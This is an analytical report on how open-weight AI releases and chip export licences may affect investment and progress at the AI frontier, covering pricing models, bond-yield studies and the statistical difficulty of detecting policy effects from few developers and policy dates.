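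## Do open releases raise or lower investment at the frontier?

If an open release gives customers a similar model without a licence fee, a frontier developer has to charge less for its next model, so its research brings in less money. But the developer may respond by developing models faster, because it can keep its prices high only for abilities that open models lack. Cheaper AI may also lead people to use more of it, which increases demand for chips.

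### When a free rival makes research more worthwhile

Suppose a leading developer is deciding whether to spend $5 billion on a new model, which it would sell for a year. Its current model earns $1 billion a month and the new one would earn $1.5 billion, an extra $6 billion over the year. Then another developer publishes a model as good as the leader's current one. The leader's current model then earns only $0.2 billion a month. Its new model would earn $1.2 billion a month until open models caught up, and $0.2 billion a month after that.

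| | Current model, a month | New model while ahead, a month | Months ahead | Extra income from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open release | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 12 | $6 billion |
| Open models catch up after 4 months | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 4 | $4 billion |
| Open models catch up after 8 months | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 8 | $8 billion |

The open release gives the leader more reason to invest if the leader's new advantage lasts more than six months, and less reason otherwise. The leader cancels the project if the advantage lasts four months, but has more reason to invest than before the release if it lasts eight, even though its income for the year falls from $18 billion to $10.4 billion.

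If open models lag by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, the leader would lose in this example, but the income figures are invented. The lag is longer for some skills, such as attacking software, so a leader might keep its advantage with some customers for much longer. A leader with less income may also have to raise more money from investors, which could slow its research even when it has a stronger reason to invest.

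Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily reduce investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how much a developer spends on making its AI safe, and in that model open weights give customers another option without changing that spending. The same could hold for spending on capability if a release lowered the leader's income by the same amount whether or not the leader built a new model.

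Heavier use of open models increases demand for chips, just as a newly licensed buyer does. If chipmakers can expand, they produce more; otherwise, fewer chips are left for frontier developers.

### Prices and market shares

Open models cost 70 to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability, according to work by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, cited in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). Demirer and colleagues also find that the market share of open models in one marketplace moves with their relative price and ability, so customers treat them as alternatives to closed models.

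It is harder to tell whether open models forced closed developers to cut their prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) groups models by their score on a test of graduate-level science and tracks the lowest price in each group. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. They fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones. In the group scoring 40 to 60%, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open models did not. *The Price of Progress* suggests that competition, rather than better technology, may explain this drop. But closed developers also compete with each other, so open models may not have caused it.

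Some open models are no longer cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost about as much as other frontier models, and offered no clear saving once its speed and the amount of text it generates to finish a task were taken into account. But other open models match closed ones on several commercially valuable tasks at much lower prices, and some American companies have moved work to Chinese models to save money.

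Anthropic's share of traffic on OpenRouter fell during June 2026 while Zhipu's open models gained, but a developer's traffic can grow even as its share falls. If its share drops from 20% to 17% while the market grows by half, its traffic rises by more than a quarter. Use of both open and closed models grew after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. However, traffic doesn't measure income, and closed developers may have kept their customers by charging less.

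### Why companies publish weights

Habibi built an economic model of a company that owns a better AI model than the best open one. The company uses its model in its own products, and it can either sell access to outsiders or publish the weights for good. Let q be the model's quality now and q′ its quality in the next period. If the company publishes,

q′ = q + ψ·K(own) + φ·K(others),

where K is the compute that the company and outsiders spend on using and adapting the model, and ψ and φ measure how much that work improves it. If the company keeps the weights, it earns fees but loses the last term. Outsiders who don't pay for access improve the open rival instead.

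The company publishes if its lead over the open rival is below a threshold, because with a small lead it can't charge much for access. Above the threshold, the fees are worth more than the help it would get from outsiders by publishing. A company that sells access also charges less than the price that would earn the most immediately, because customers who switch to the open rival help to improve it. A closed developer may therefore cut its prices to slow down an open competitor.

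The threshold rises then falls with the size of the company, which Habibi measures by its share of the products that could use the AI model. A small company has few products that would benefit from outside improvements, and it needs the fees. A medium-sized company has enough products to gain a lot from those improvements. A company that owns most of the products does so much of the work itself that outsiders add little. Habibi thinks even the largest technology companies are far from that point. Patent applications for software that generates language cover many technical fields, and IBM, which has filed the most, is active in only 25% of those fields, while Meta is active in 11%.

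His data on 86 releases partly support this. Developers were less likely to publish a model the larger its lead, but its absolute quality made almost no difference once he accounted for the lead. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers. That fits the rising half of the curve, but no developer in the data is large enough to test the falling half. The theory also assumes that companies publish to make money. Chinese developers receive support from state investment funds and public computing centres, so they may be able to publish models that a company relying on sales would keep closed.

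Habibi also asks when a company would build a new AI model. The better the best open model is, the less a new one is generally worth, until only large companies find it profitable. This is the most direct prediction that open releases reduce investment, but it partly follows from how he sets up costs. He assumes that the cost of a new model is proportional to the quality of the best open one. If the new model and the best open one both double in quality, the cost doubles, but with his baseline numbers the profit in each period rises by only about 76%. Better open models therefore make development less attractive in his calculation even if they take no extra customers.

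Other economic models of openness cover release decisions and fees but include little about frontier investment. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a developer that opens its model gives up fees but makes the model easier for another company to adapt. In this setup, developers tend to open weaker models and keep stronger ones closed, as in Habibi's data.

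In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a developer that chooses its fee and its openness together. A developer that expects to lose its customer to a new competitor may be fully open and still charge a high fee, since openness in their model includes tools and documentation as well as weights. If the government requires full openness, a developer that had kept its fee low to hold on to the customer may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee. Both economic models take the quality of the original AI model as given, so neither can predict whether openness leads developers to build better AI models.

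### Comparing investment before and after a release

Because developers choose which models to publish, comparing investment before and after open releases gives a biased estimate. A developer that has fallen behind may publish its model because it can't sell access, and may cut its research budget for the same reason. Its spending would then fall after the release even if publishing had no effect. The bias could also go the other way. Large technology companies are more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, and their spending on AI was already growing quickly.

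Companies also switch between open and closed releases. Xu and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but did not release those of Muse Spark, introduced in April 2026. A researcher comparing Meta's spending before and after that change would need to know why Meta made it. If Meta closed the model because it was better than its predecessors, any later rise in spending might be due to the better model rather than the decision to close it.

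The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model was less deliberate than an ordinary release, but it came so soon before GPT-4 that their effects on investment would be almost impossible to separate.

### Bond yields around open and closed releases

Some economists look for the effects of AI releases in the bond market. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. If people expect to become much richer, they have less reason to save, so they buy fewer bonds and yields should rise. Yields should also rise if people think AI might kill everyone, because savings would then be useless.

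Björkegren measured US government bond yields from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and August 2025. Long-term yields rose by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the median open release and fell by about 10 around the median closed one. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

Many of the releases came close together, so he also used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all the releases within 15 trading days of it. In this regression, 30-year yields rose by 11 to 15 basis points around open releases and fell by 13 to 18 around closed ones. The difference is statistically clear. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in several of his checks it was hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in yields.

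The regression assumes that the effects of nearby releases add up and that every release of the same kind has the same effect. It can barely separate the effects of releases that almost coincide. OpenAI published its open gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and released the closed GPT-5 two days later, so nearly every day that counts towards one also counts towards the other.

Björkegren was following up a finding in Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). For the July 2026 version, they studied 30 release dates from four developers whose leading models are closed, and found that yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities. The fall was concentrated around the 17 dates when users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier. This agrees with Björkegren's result for closed models. But Andrews and Farboodi got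 similar results when they added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open. Björkegren's near-zero average may therefore depend on the other open releases he included, such as those from Alibaba and Mistral.

A simple version of the theory shows what these changes could mean. If uncertainty about the future stays the same, the yield after inflation is

r = ρ + h + 2g,

where ρ measures how impatient people are and g is the expected annual growth in consumption. The annual probability of an event that makes money worthless, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, is h. The 2 is an assumed value for how strongly people prefer steady consumption. A fall of 10 basis points in r then means that investors expect growth to be 0.05 percentage points lower, or that they think h is 0.1 percentage points lower. Andrews and Farboodi's own estimates for an average release are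 almost the same. Read this way, Björkegren's result would mean that investors expect open releases to speed up economic growth and closed releases to slow it down, or that they think open releases make extreme outcomes more likely.

Yields can also fall when investors expect faster growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, which makes government bonds safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account. At that ratio, a fall of 10 basis points would mean about 0.014 percentage points more growth. A fall in yields could therefore reflect expectations of either slower or faster growth, depending on the theory. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign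 that the price of insurance against a US government default changed around the time of releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Open and closed releases could also move bond yields in opposite directions even if they speed up AI equally. Björkegren suggests that open models allow more kinds of companies to invest in AI, and those companies may need to borrow, which could raise yields. Investors might also expect closed models to enrich a few technology companies and open ones to spread the gains more widely. If wealthy shareholders save most of their gains, they buy more bonds and yields fall.

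Forecasts of general AI are a more direct measure of expected progress than yields, and they shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases. This suggests that the difference in yields comes from something other than expected progress at the frontier. The direct effect on investment is also small, because a rise of 10 basis points adds $100 million a year to the cost of borrowing $100 billion, a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on data centres.

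### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, and journalists attributed the fall to R1. Investors seem to have worried that developers would need fewer chips if they could train strong models cheaply.

The fall in Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of the expected effect on frontier AI. The price falls if investors expect Nvidia to sell fewer chips or earn less on each one. But if developers need fewer chips because their methods have improved, Nvidia could lose sales while frontier AI advances faster.

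It is also unclear how much of the fall the published weights caused. R1 came from a Chinese developer, was cheap to use and performed well, and it might have alarmed investors just as much if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. DeepSeek had already published the best-known evidence of its low training costs in December, with V3. R1 was an unusual release, too. Björkegren found some signs that shares in American AI companies do worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the estimates were too imprecise to settle the question.

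*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that demand for compute did not fall, despite fears of a drop in chip purchases, and that American laboratories published open models of their own. Capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was more than 80% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

That increase doesn't show that R1 raised investment. Spending might have doubled without R1, in which case R1 lowered it. Reasoning models were also becoming more common, and they use a lot of compute to answer each question, so developers had reason to buy more chips whether or not anyone published weights.

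Capability data can't settle the question either. Frontier progress sped up only four months before R1 was released, which is too short a period to establish how the faster pace would have continued without R1.

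## How much can be inferred from so few developers and policy dates?

Only a few companies set the pace of frontier AI, and governments have changed the rules on chips only a few times. From February 2024 to June 2026, the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In Epoch AI's table, only three companies set those 17 records, with 12 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. If a policy had affected only OpenAI, an analyst could have compared OpenAI with only two other record-setting companies.

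### A test with four possible results

Suppose a rule cuts developer A off from chips, but not B, C or D. A's pace then falls by 4 points a year, B's stays the same, C's rises by 1 and D's by 2. The average change for B, C and D is a rise of 1, so the difference-in-differences estimate is −4 − 1 = −5.

A permutation test measures how unusual that estimate would be if the rule had no effect. In that case, A's label as the affected developer is arbitrary, so the analyst can recalculate the estimate with each of the other developers in A's place. The results are about 0.3 for B, 1.7 for C and 3 for D. The p-value is the share of all four estimates that are at least as large as A's, ignoring the sign. Only A's is that large, so the p-value is 1/4, or 0.25, and it would still be 0.25 if A's pace had fallen by 400 points.

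Researchers usually want a p-value of 0.05 or less. With one affected developer, a permutation test can reach that only if there are at least 20 developers in total. With two affected developers, it needs at least seven, because there are 21 ways to choose two from seven. The test also assumes that officials were equally likely to pick any of the developers, which is rarely true of export rules.

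Policy dates have the same problem. The frontier's current pace began in September 2024, and the two years after that contain only four separate six-month periods. Comparing the six months after a rule with the other three periods therefore can't give a p-value below 0.25 either. Collecting more data on each date doesn't help much. For example, the GitHub study by Jin and colleagues covered many projects but only four policy events.

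### Why clustered standard errors mislead

Ordinary standard errors treat observations as independent. But models from one developer share researchers, chips and data, so ten of them provide much less information than ten models from ten developers. The usual correction is to use clustered standard errors, which allow errors to be correlated within a group (here a developer) and treat only the groups as independent. This correction relies on averaging over many groups, but Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations, for example, come from only four companies.

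The clustered formula fails badly when only one group is affected. Let v be the variance of the random part of each developer's change. The estimate is A's change minus the average change of three other developers, so its true variance is v + v/3 = 4v/3. The formula estimates this variance from residuals, the part of each change that the regression leaves unexplained. But one of the regression's coefficients applies only to A, so the regression fits A's change perfectly and A's residual is zero. The formula then treats A's change as if it had no random part, and gives a variance of 2v/9 on average, one-sixth of the true value.

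In the example, the clustered standard error is 0.47, so the estimate of −5 appears to be more than ten standard errors from zero. If the changes are normally distributed and the rule had no effect, the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors would still produce a significant result about half the time. The common corrections for a small number of groups reduce this to about 27%, still about five times the intended 5%.

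The wild bootstrap is a popular alternative. The analyst fits the regression assuming the rule had no effect and keeps the residuals, then tosses a coin for each developer to decide whether to keep or reverse the signs of all its residuals. Adding these residuals back to the fitted values creates an artificial data set in which the rule has no effect, from which the analyst recalculates the test statistic. The coin tosses and recalculation are repeated, and the p-value is the share of artificial statistics at least as large as the real one.

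With four developers, there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of signs. Reversing no signs reproduces the real data, and reversing all of them gives a statistic of the same size in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Some versions use six multipliers instead of two, which gives 1,296 patterns and removes this limit, but the evidence still comes from four developers. The method is also unreliable when only one developer is affected, and can reject the null hypothesis far too rarely or far too often.

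Stronger assumptions can produce a smaller p-value from the same four changes. If all four come from one normal distribution, a standard t-test gives a p-value just under 0.05. Three comparison developers are too few to check that assumption.

### Could the frontier series show an effect?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Suppose that a policy took effect in September 2025, between the sixth and seventh of these records, and immediately moved the frontier up or down by δ points. The analyst fits

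score = a + b·t + δ·P + error,

where t is time and P is 0 before the policy and 1 after it. With the actual dates of the 13 records, the standard error of δ is about 1.3 points. It would be half that if the slope b were known, but a step upwards looks much like a slightly steeper line.

| True shift in the frontier | Size in index points | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
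| Three weeks | 0.8 | 9% |
| Three months | 3.5 | about 70% |
| Six months | 7 | over 99% |

We would expect giving the leader 10% more compute to have an effect of about three weeks, and this test would miss an effect of that size ten times out of eleven. The effect would have to be about 3.9 points, or fifteen weeks, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Changes of pace are harder to detect. If another year brought seven more records, the analyst could reliably detect only a change of at least about 5 points a year, which is more than a third of the current pace. A second year would reduce that minimum to about 2.4 points a year.

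These figures are optimistic because they assume that records deviate from the line independently of one another. In the nine fields Yin and Wang studied, records came in bursts separated by long waits, and when a field had gone a long time without a record, the next one tended to take longer to arrive. The number of records therefore varied much more than it would if records were independent. In Epoch AI's series, the wait between records has ranged from 16 to 104 days, so three months without a record would be weak evidence that a policy had slowed the frontier.

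A six-month effect would be visible, but the test can't identify its cause, as the acceleration of 2024 illustrates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the acceleration to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. But a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the fitted break falls in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and that several older-style models already follow the faster trend. An analyst who allowed five months for a chip rule to affect models could attribute the same break to the controls of October 2023.

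Automatic searches for a break also produce many false alarms. In simulations with moderate noise, the procedure that Ho and colleagues used detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but its false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14 to 54% depending on the conditions. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the procedure detected every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real at the average false-alarm rate.

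### Errors in scores and compute

Epoch AI estimates all its scores together, so new test results can change an old model's score. In an earlier edition of its table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-5.2 is a quarter of a point ahead. That 2.2-point change equals about eight weeks of frontier progress. Researchers should save the edition they used and repeat the analysis on a later one.

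Saturated benchmarks make errors in estimated capability larger. In the index's formula, a small rise in capability raises a benchmark score in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions the model gets right. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so an error of one percentage point in the score causes an error in estimated capability about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that progress is outpacing the tests meant to measure it. Newer, harder tests help only partly, because few models do well on them at first, which, as Ho and colleagues note, makes their difficulty hard to estimate.

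The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder of June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress. Models scored on the same tests probably share some of that error, which would explain why the scores lie closer to the trend line than their intervals suggest. But shared error could mislead a before-and-after study, because the scores of all later models may shift together if developers move to a new set of tests around the time of a policy.

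Errors can also differ between groups. Developers may report only their best results, and they can tune models to well-known tests. Epoch AI adds its own evaluations and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting. If developers of open models tune more than others do, the gap between open and closed models will look too small.

Compute figures are worse, especially for the models that matter most. Epoch AI is confident in its estimate for DeepSeek's V3, whose developer published the details, but it lists the training compute of o1, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro as unknown. It has only speculative figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which imply that Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5. GPT-5 nevertheless scores three points higher, so a comparison of these two models alone would wrongly suggest that more compute makes models worse.

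Random errors in compute usually bias its estimated effect towards zero. If V is the variance of true log compute across models and E is the variance of the error, a simple regression gives on average

true effect × V/(V + E).

When random errors in the compute figures vary as much as the true values, the estimated effect of compute is half the true effect. But if outsiders guess a model's compute partly from how well it performs, the errors are no longer random and the estimated effect may be too large.

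### When the policy also changes the comparison group

Interference between Chinese and American developers biases a comparison of the two, and the direction of the bias depends on whether the policy speeds up or slows down the Americans. In the invented cases below, a chip rule alone slows Chinese developers by 3 points a year.

| What passes between the countries | True effect in China | True effect in the United States | Estimate |
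|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| American developers get the chips withheld from China | −3 | +1 | −4 |
| American developers have fewer Chinese findings to learn from | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| American developers get the chips, and Chinese developers learn from the better American models | −2.5 | +1 | −3.5 |

The difference-in-differences estimate exaggerates the harm to China if the rule helps American developers, and understates it if the rule slows them down.

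Developers everywhere buy chips from the same few suppliers and read the same papers, so adding another comparison country wouldn't solve this problem. A policy that changes the world price of chips leaves no group unaffected. Researchers therefore need a structural model or a forecast to estimate what would have happened worldwide without the policy.

### An effect that stays below the frontier

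Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, while Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. A large effect on Chinese capability could therefore have left the series for frontier capability unchanged.

A follower's gain may still raise the chance that its next model sets a record. Suppose that the leader's next model will on average score 5 points higher than the follower's, roughly the frontier's lead over Kimi K3 when it came out, and that each score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The follower then has about a 4% chance of scoring higher than the leader. If a licence raises the follower's average by 2 points, that chance rises to 14%. But the higher of the two scores rises by only 0.17 points on average, or about four days of frontier progress. The standard error in the power calculation was 1.3 points,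 nearly eight times as large.

The recorded frontier is the highest score, so measurement error also pushes it up. If five equally good models are tested and each score has a random error of one point, the best score will be 1.2 points too high on average. With ten models, it will be 1.5 points too high. If open releases lead more developers to publish comparable models, the recorded frontier can therefore rise by more than a week's progress even if no model is better.

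### Choosing the lag afterwards

A licensed chip needs at least four to six months to affect a new model, and American rules have often changed within that time. The changes of December 2024, April 2025, July 2025 and December 2025 were four, three and five months apart, so the effects of one change would start to appear only around the time of the next, or later.

An analyst who doesn't know the lag can also try several, which raises the chance of a false positive. Testing six policy dates with four possible lags each makes 24 tests. If none of the policies had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Tests on overlapping periods aren't independent, so the actual chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the best result can't tell how many others the analyst tried.

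### What the remedies cost

In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller use placebos to test a synthetic control estimate. They treat each unaffected unit as if the policy had applied to it, build a synthetic version of that unit, and measure how far the real unit departs from it after the policy date. The policy's estimated effect is convincing only if it is unusually large compared with these placebo effects. Because this is a permutation test, it needs at least 19 comparison units to reach a p-value as low as 0.05. There aren't 19 countries near the frontier, and there probably aren't 19 independent developers either.

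Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber's *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* (2011) covers the case of a single affected group. Random changes in the comparison groups average out when there are many of them, but the affected group's own random change remains in the estimate. Conley and Taber use the spread of changes among the unaffected groups to judge how large that random change might be. Their method requires many comparison groups whose random changes have the same distribution as the affected group's.

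That requirement fails if some groups are noisier than others. Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto (2019), in *Inference in Differences-in-Differences with Few Treated Groups and Heteroskedasticity*, estimate how the variance depends on group size and rescale the changes accordingly. If the variance is A + B/M for a group with M observations, with A = 1 and B = 9, then a developer with one model has a variance of 10 and a developer with nine models has a variance of 2. Without the adjustment, an analyst who compared a large affected developer with many small ones would be too cautious and could miss a real effect.

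Both methods suit data with dozens of groups, such as companies, products or cities. With that many groups, researchers can draw reliable inferences about revenue, trade or code, but not about frontier capability.

In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), Charles Manski proposed reporting every effect that the data and stated assumptions allow. Suppose that the frontier rises from 160 to 174 points in the year after a licence. Without the licence it would have been at least 160, because a record can't fall. If we also assume that it would have risen no more than twice as fast as it did with the licence, it would have been at most 188. The licence's effect then lies between −14 and +14 points, so it could have raised the frontier, lowered it or made no difference.

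Assuming that the frontier would have gained between 12 and 16 points narrows the range to between −2 and +2, or about seven weeks either way. But that range is only as believable as the assumption. Any precise estimate requires a precise assumption about what would otherwise have happened, and reporting bounds makes that assumption explicit.

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2023) apply a similar idea to diverging trends in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*. They measure how much the affected and comparison groups diverged from one period to the next before the policy, then allow the divergence in each later period to be up to m times the largest earlier one. If the estimate for the first year is −3 points and the largest earlier divergence was 1 point, the effect lies between −3 − m and −3 + m, so it is negative as long as m is below 3. Divergence can accumulate, so the margin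 in the second year is 2m. Sampling error widens both ranges further.

This method needs a long run of data from before the policy, which Epoch AI's China series doesn't have. The Chinese lag has varied by ten months since 2023. The controls may have caused some of that variation, but if even half of it is normal, it could hide a three-month effect.

Researchers can prevent selective reporting by registering a study before the policy date. They could still do this before the mid-February 2027 deadline in the American rule on foreign data centres. The plan would name the Chinese developers that depend on rented foreign chips, the comparison developers, the edition of the index and the lag. It would also specify what to do if a developer withholds a model. Researchers could not then adapt the plan, and the study may fail if the government moves the deadline or a developer's reliance on foreign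 chips turns out to be secret. Registration also doesn't increase the number of developers. If two of seven Chinese developers depended on foreign chips, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, or 0.048, and that would require those two to have the most extreme result of all 21 possible pairs.

A forecast of the frontier made before the rule could serve as the counterfactual. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI projected that a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 would score about 170, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.4. That range covers almost nine months of progress. A slowdown might also produce no new record, leaving nothing to compare with the forecast for that date.

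## How can a Bayesian causal model combine the evidence?

No single data set is large enough to measure how a licence or an open release affects frontier AI. But we have partial evidence about many of the steps in between, such as deliveries, factory output and the value of extra compute. A Bayesian causal model can combine this evidence into a range for the final effect.

### A causal graph for a chip licence

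A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For a licence, the main chain is

policy → permitted chips → delivered chips → total compute → frontier capability.

Experiments need chips too, so there is a second path from compute to the frontier:

total compute → algorithms → frontier capability.

In the graph, arrows run from expected demand for AI to policy, delivered chips, total compute and algorithms. The graph can't contain a loop, so it needs separate variables for each year to represent the feedback from better models to chip spending, with this year's capability affecting next year's compute.

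An analyst can use the graph to decide which variables to adjust for. Adjusting for a variable means comparing only cases in which it has the same value. Expected demand affects both the policy and the frontier, so the analyst should adjust for it. Delivered chips are a mediator, meaning they lie on the path from the licence to the frontier. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, a mediator's path is part of the total effect, so adjusting for delivered chips removes the effect the analyst wants to measure.

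Adjusting for delivered chips also creates a false association, because both the licence and expected demand affect them. Suppose that a licence adds one unit of delivered chips, that each unit of demand adds another, and that

frontier = 0.3 × delivered chips + demand.

The licence raises the frontier by 0.3. But if two years had the same number of delivered chips and only one had a licence, the year with the licence must have had one unit less demand. An analyst who compares such years will conclude that the licence lowers the frontier by 1. A variable with two causes, like delivered chips here, is called a collider.

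*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends against controlling for anything that happens after the treatment. Chip prices before a licence are a reasonable measure of expected demand, but prices afterwards partly reflect the licence, so this advice applies to them.

Statistics alone can't determine which variables to adjust for. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (2023) presents four simulated data sets in which an unadjusted regression gives the same slope. In two of them, a third variable has nearly the same correlation with the outcome, but the analyst should adjust for it in only one. The analyst has to draw the arrows in the causal diagram from knowledge of how the licence, the chip market and the laboratories work.

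### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

A prior is how probable somebody considers a hypothesis before seeing new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the posterior, or updated probability.

For example, an analyst in January 2026 might have considered three ways Beijing could treat licensed H200s. By November, large Chinese companies had reportedly received less than a tenth of those chips. The priors and likelihoods here are invented.

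| Beijing's policy | Share delivered | Prior | Likelihood of the evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nearly all | 5% | 20% | 80% | 53% |
| Ration | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Admit most | 80% | 50% | 4% | 7% |

The evidence lowers the expected share of chips delivered from 47% to 16%. An analyst who began 90% sure that Beijing would admit most of the chips, and gave each of the two alternatives 5%, would still expect 36% to be delivered after seeing the same evidence.

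Structural models can supply priors, which natural experiments then update. Suppose that a structural model predicts that a policy lowers the frontier by 0.3 index points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that a natural experiment gives an estimate of −2 with a standard error of 1.3, as in the earlier power calculation. If both errors are normally distributed, each estimate's weight is one divided by its variance:

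posterior mean = (−0.3/0.3² − 2/1.3²)/(1/0.3² + 1/1.3²) = −0.39.

The experiment gets only 5% of the weight, so it hardly changes the prediction. If the analyst trusted the structural model less and gave its prediction a standard deviation of 2 points, the posterior mean would be −1.5. With so little frontier data, the result depends mostly on how much the analyst trusts the structural model.

### Bayesian structural time series

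A Bayesian model can also estimate the counterfactual from data recorded over time. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models*, describe the outcome y at time t as

y_t = μ_t + βx_t + ε_t.

Here μ_t is a trend whose level and slope can drift, x_t is a comparison series, β measures how closely the outcome follows it, and ε_t is noise. The model can include many comparison series, each with a prior probability of having no influence. The method fits the model to data from before the policy, then uses the later values of the comparison series to simulate many paths that the outcome could have taken without the policy. Subtracting each path from the observed outcome gives a distribution for the effect.

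Brodersen and colleagues at Google tested this on an advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 American regions, chosen at random. Using the other regions for comparison, they estimated that the campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 22%, with a 95% interval of 13 to 30%. Their estimate of the extra visits was within 5% of one from a conventional analysis of the experiment. When they replaced the comparison regions with data on web searches related to the advertiser's industry, the estimated increase was 21%.

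The method assumes that the policy doesn't affect the comparison series. The campaign would have looked less effective than it was if it had also raised visits in the comparison regions, and more effective if it had lowered them. An analyst could similarly overstate the effect of a chip licence by comparing Chinese developers with American ones who lose chips to them.

Industry-wide searches worked as a comparison because one advertiser hardly affects a whole industry. But a licence for a million chips may affect the whole chip market, and it is hard to think of a data series that closely tracks frontier AI without depending on chips.

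Small effects are also hard to detect. In simulations with six months of data after the change, Brodersen and colleagues missed a 1% increase about 90% of the time. Their estimates also became much less accurate when the series began to behave differently partway through, as frontier progress did when reasoning models arrived.

### A model of a licence for one million chips

No published Bayesian model seems to cover the whole chain from a licence or an open release to the frontier. The closest is probably the smuggling estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers one input. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the result. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that uncertainty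 comes from the share of smuggling that journalists and prosecutors have found, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80%.

The following model of the whole chain is an illustration. Its ranges are judgements based on the evidence so far, and different ones would give different answers. The follower is a leading Chinese developer whose compute rises by the same percentage as China's total. With N = 1 million chips,

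follower's gain = c × ln(1 + N·d·u/D)/ln 1.1.

Here d is the share of chips delivered, leaving out any that the buyers would have replaced with rented or smuggled ones. The share of delivered chips used for developing models is u, D is China's existing development compute, and c is the number of days of frontier progress that 10% more compute is worth. The frontier gains a share s of the follower's gain, but loses the compute that the licence takes from other buyers:

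change at the frontier = s × follower's gain − c × N·d·q/(W × ln 1.1).

Each delivered chip reduces the compute of buyers outside China by q chips' worth, and W is those buyers' total compute. The formula leaves out chips that Nvidia makes but never delivers. D and W are in H100-equivalents, and an H200 counts as one H100 because both do eight-bit arithmetic at the same speed.

Each input has a 5% chance of lying below its range and a 5% chance of lying above it. The middle value is the median, and the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The last two columns show the result, in days of frontier progress, when one input is set to each end of its range and every other input stays at its middle value.

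| Input | Range | Middle | Follower's gain | Change at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share delivered (d) | 5% to 80% | 20% | 2 to 32 | +0.04 to +0.5 |
| Share used for development (u) | 30% to 90% | 52% | 5 to 14 | 0 to +0.4 |
| China's development compute (D) | 4 million to 1 million | 2 million | 4 to 17 | −0.02 to +0.5 |
| Days per 10% more compute (c) | 8 to 32 | 16 | 4 to 17 | +0.1 to +0.3 |
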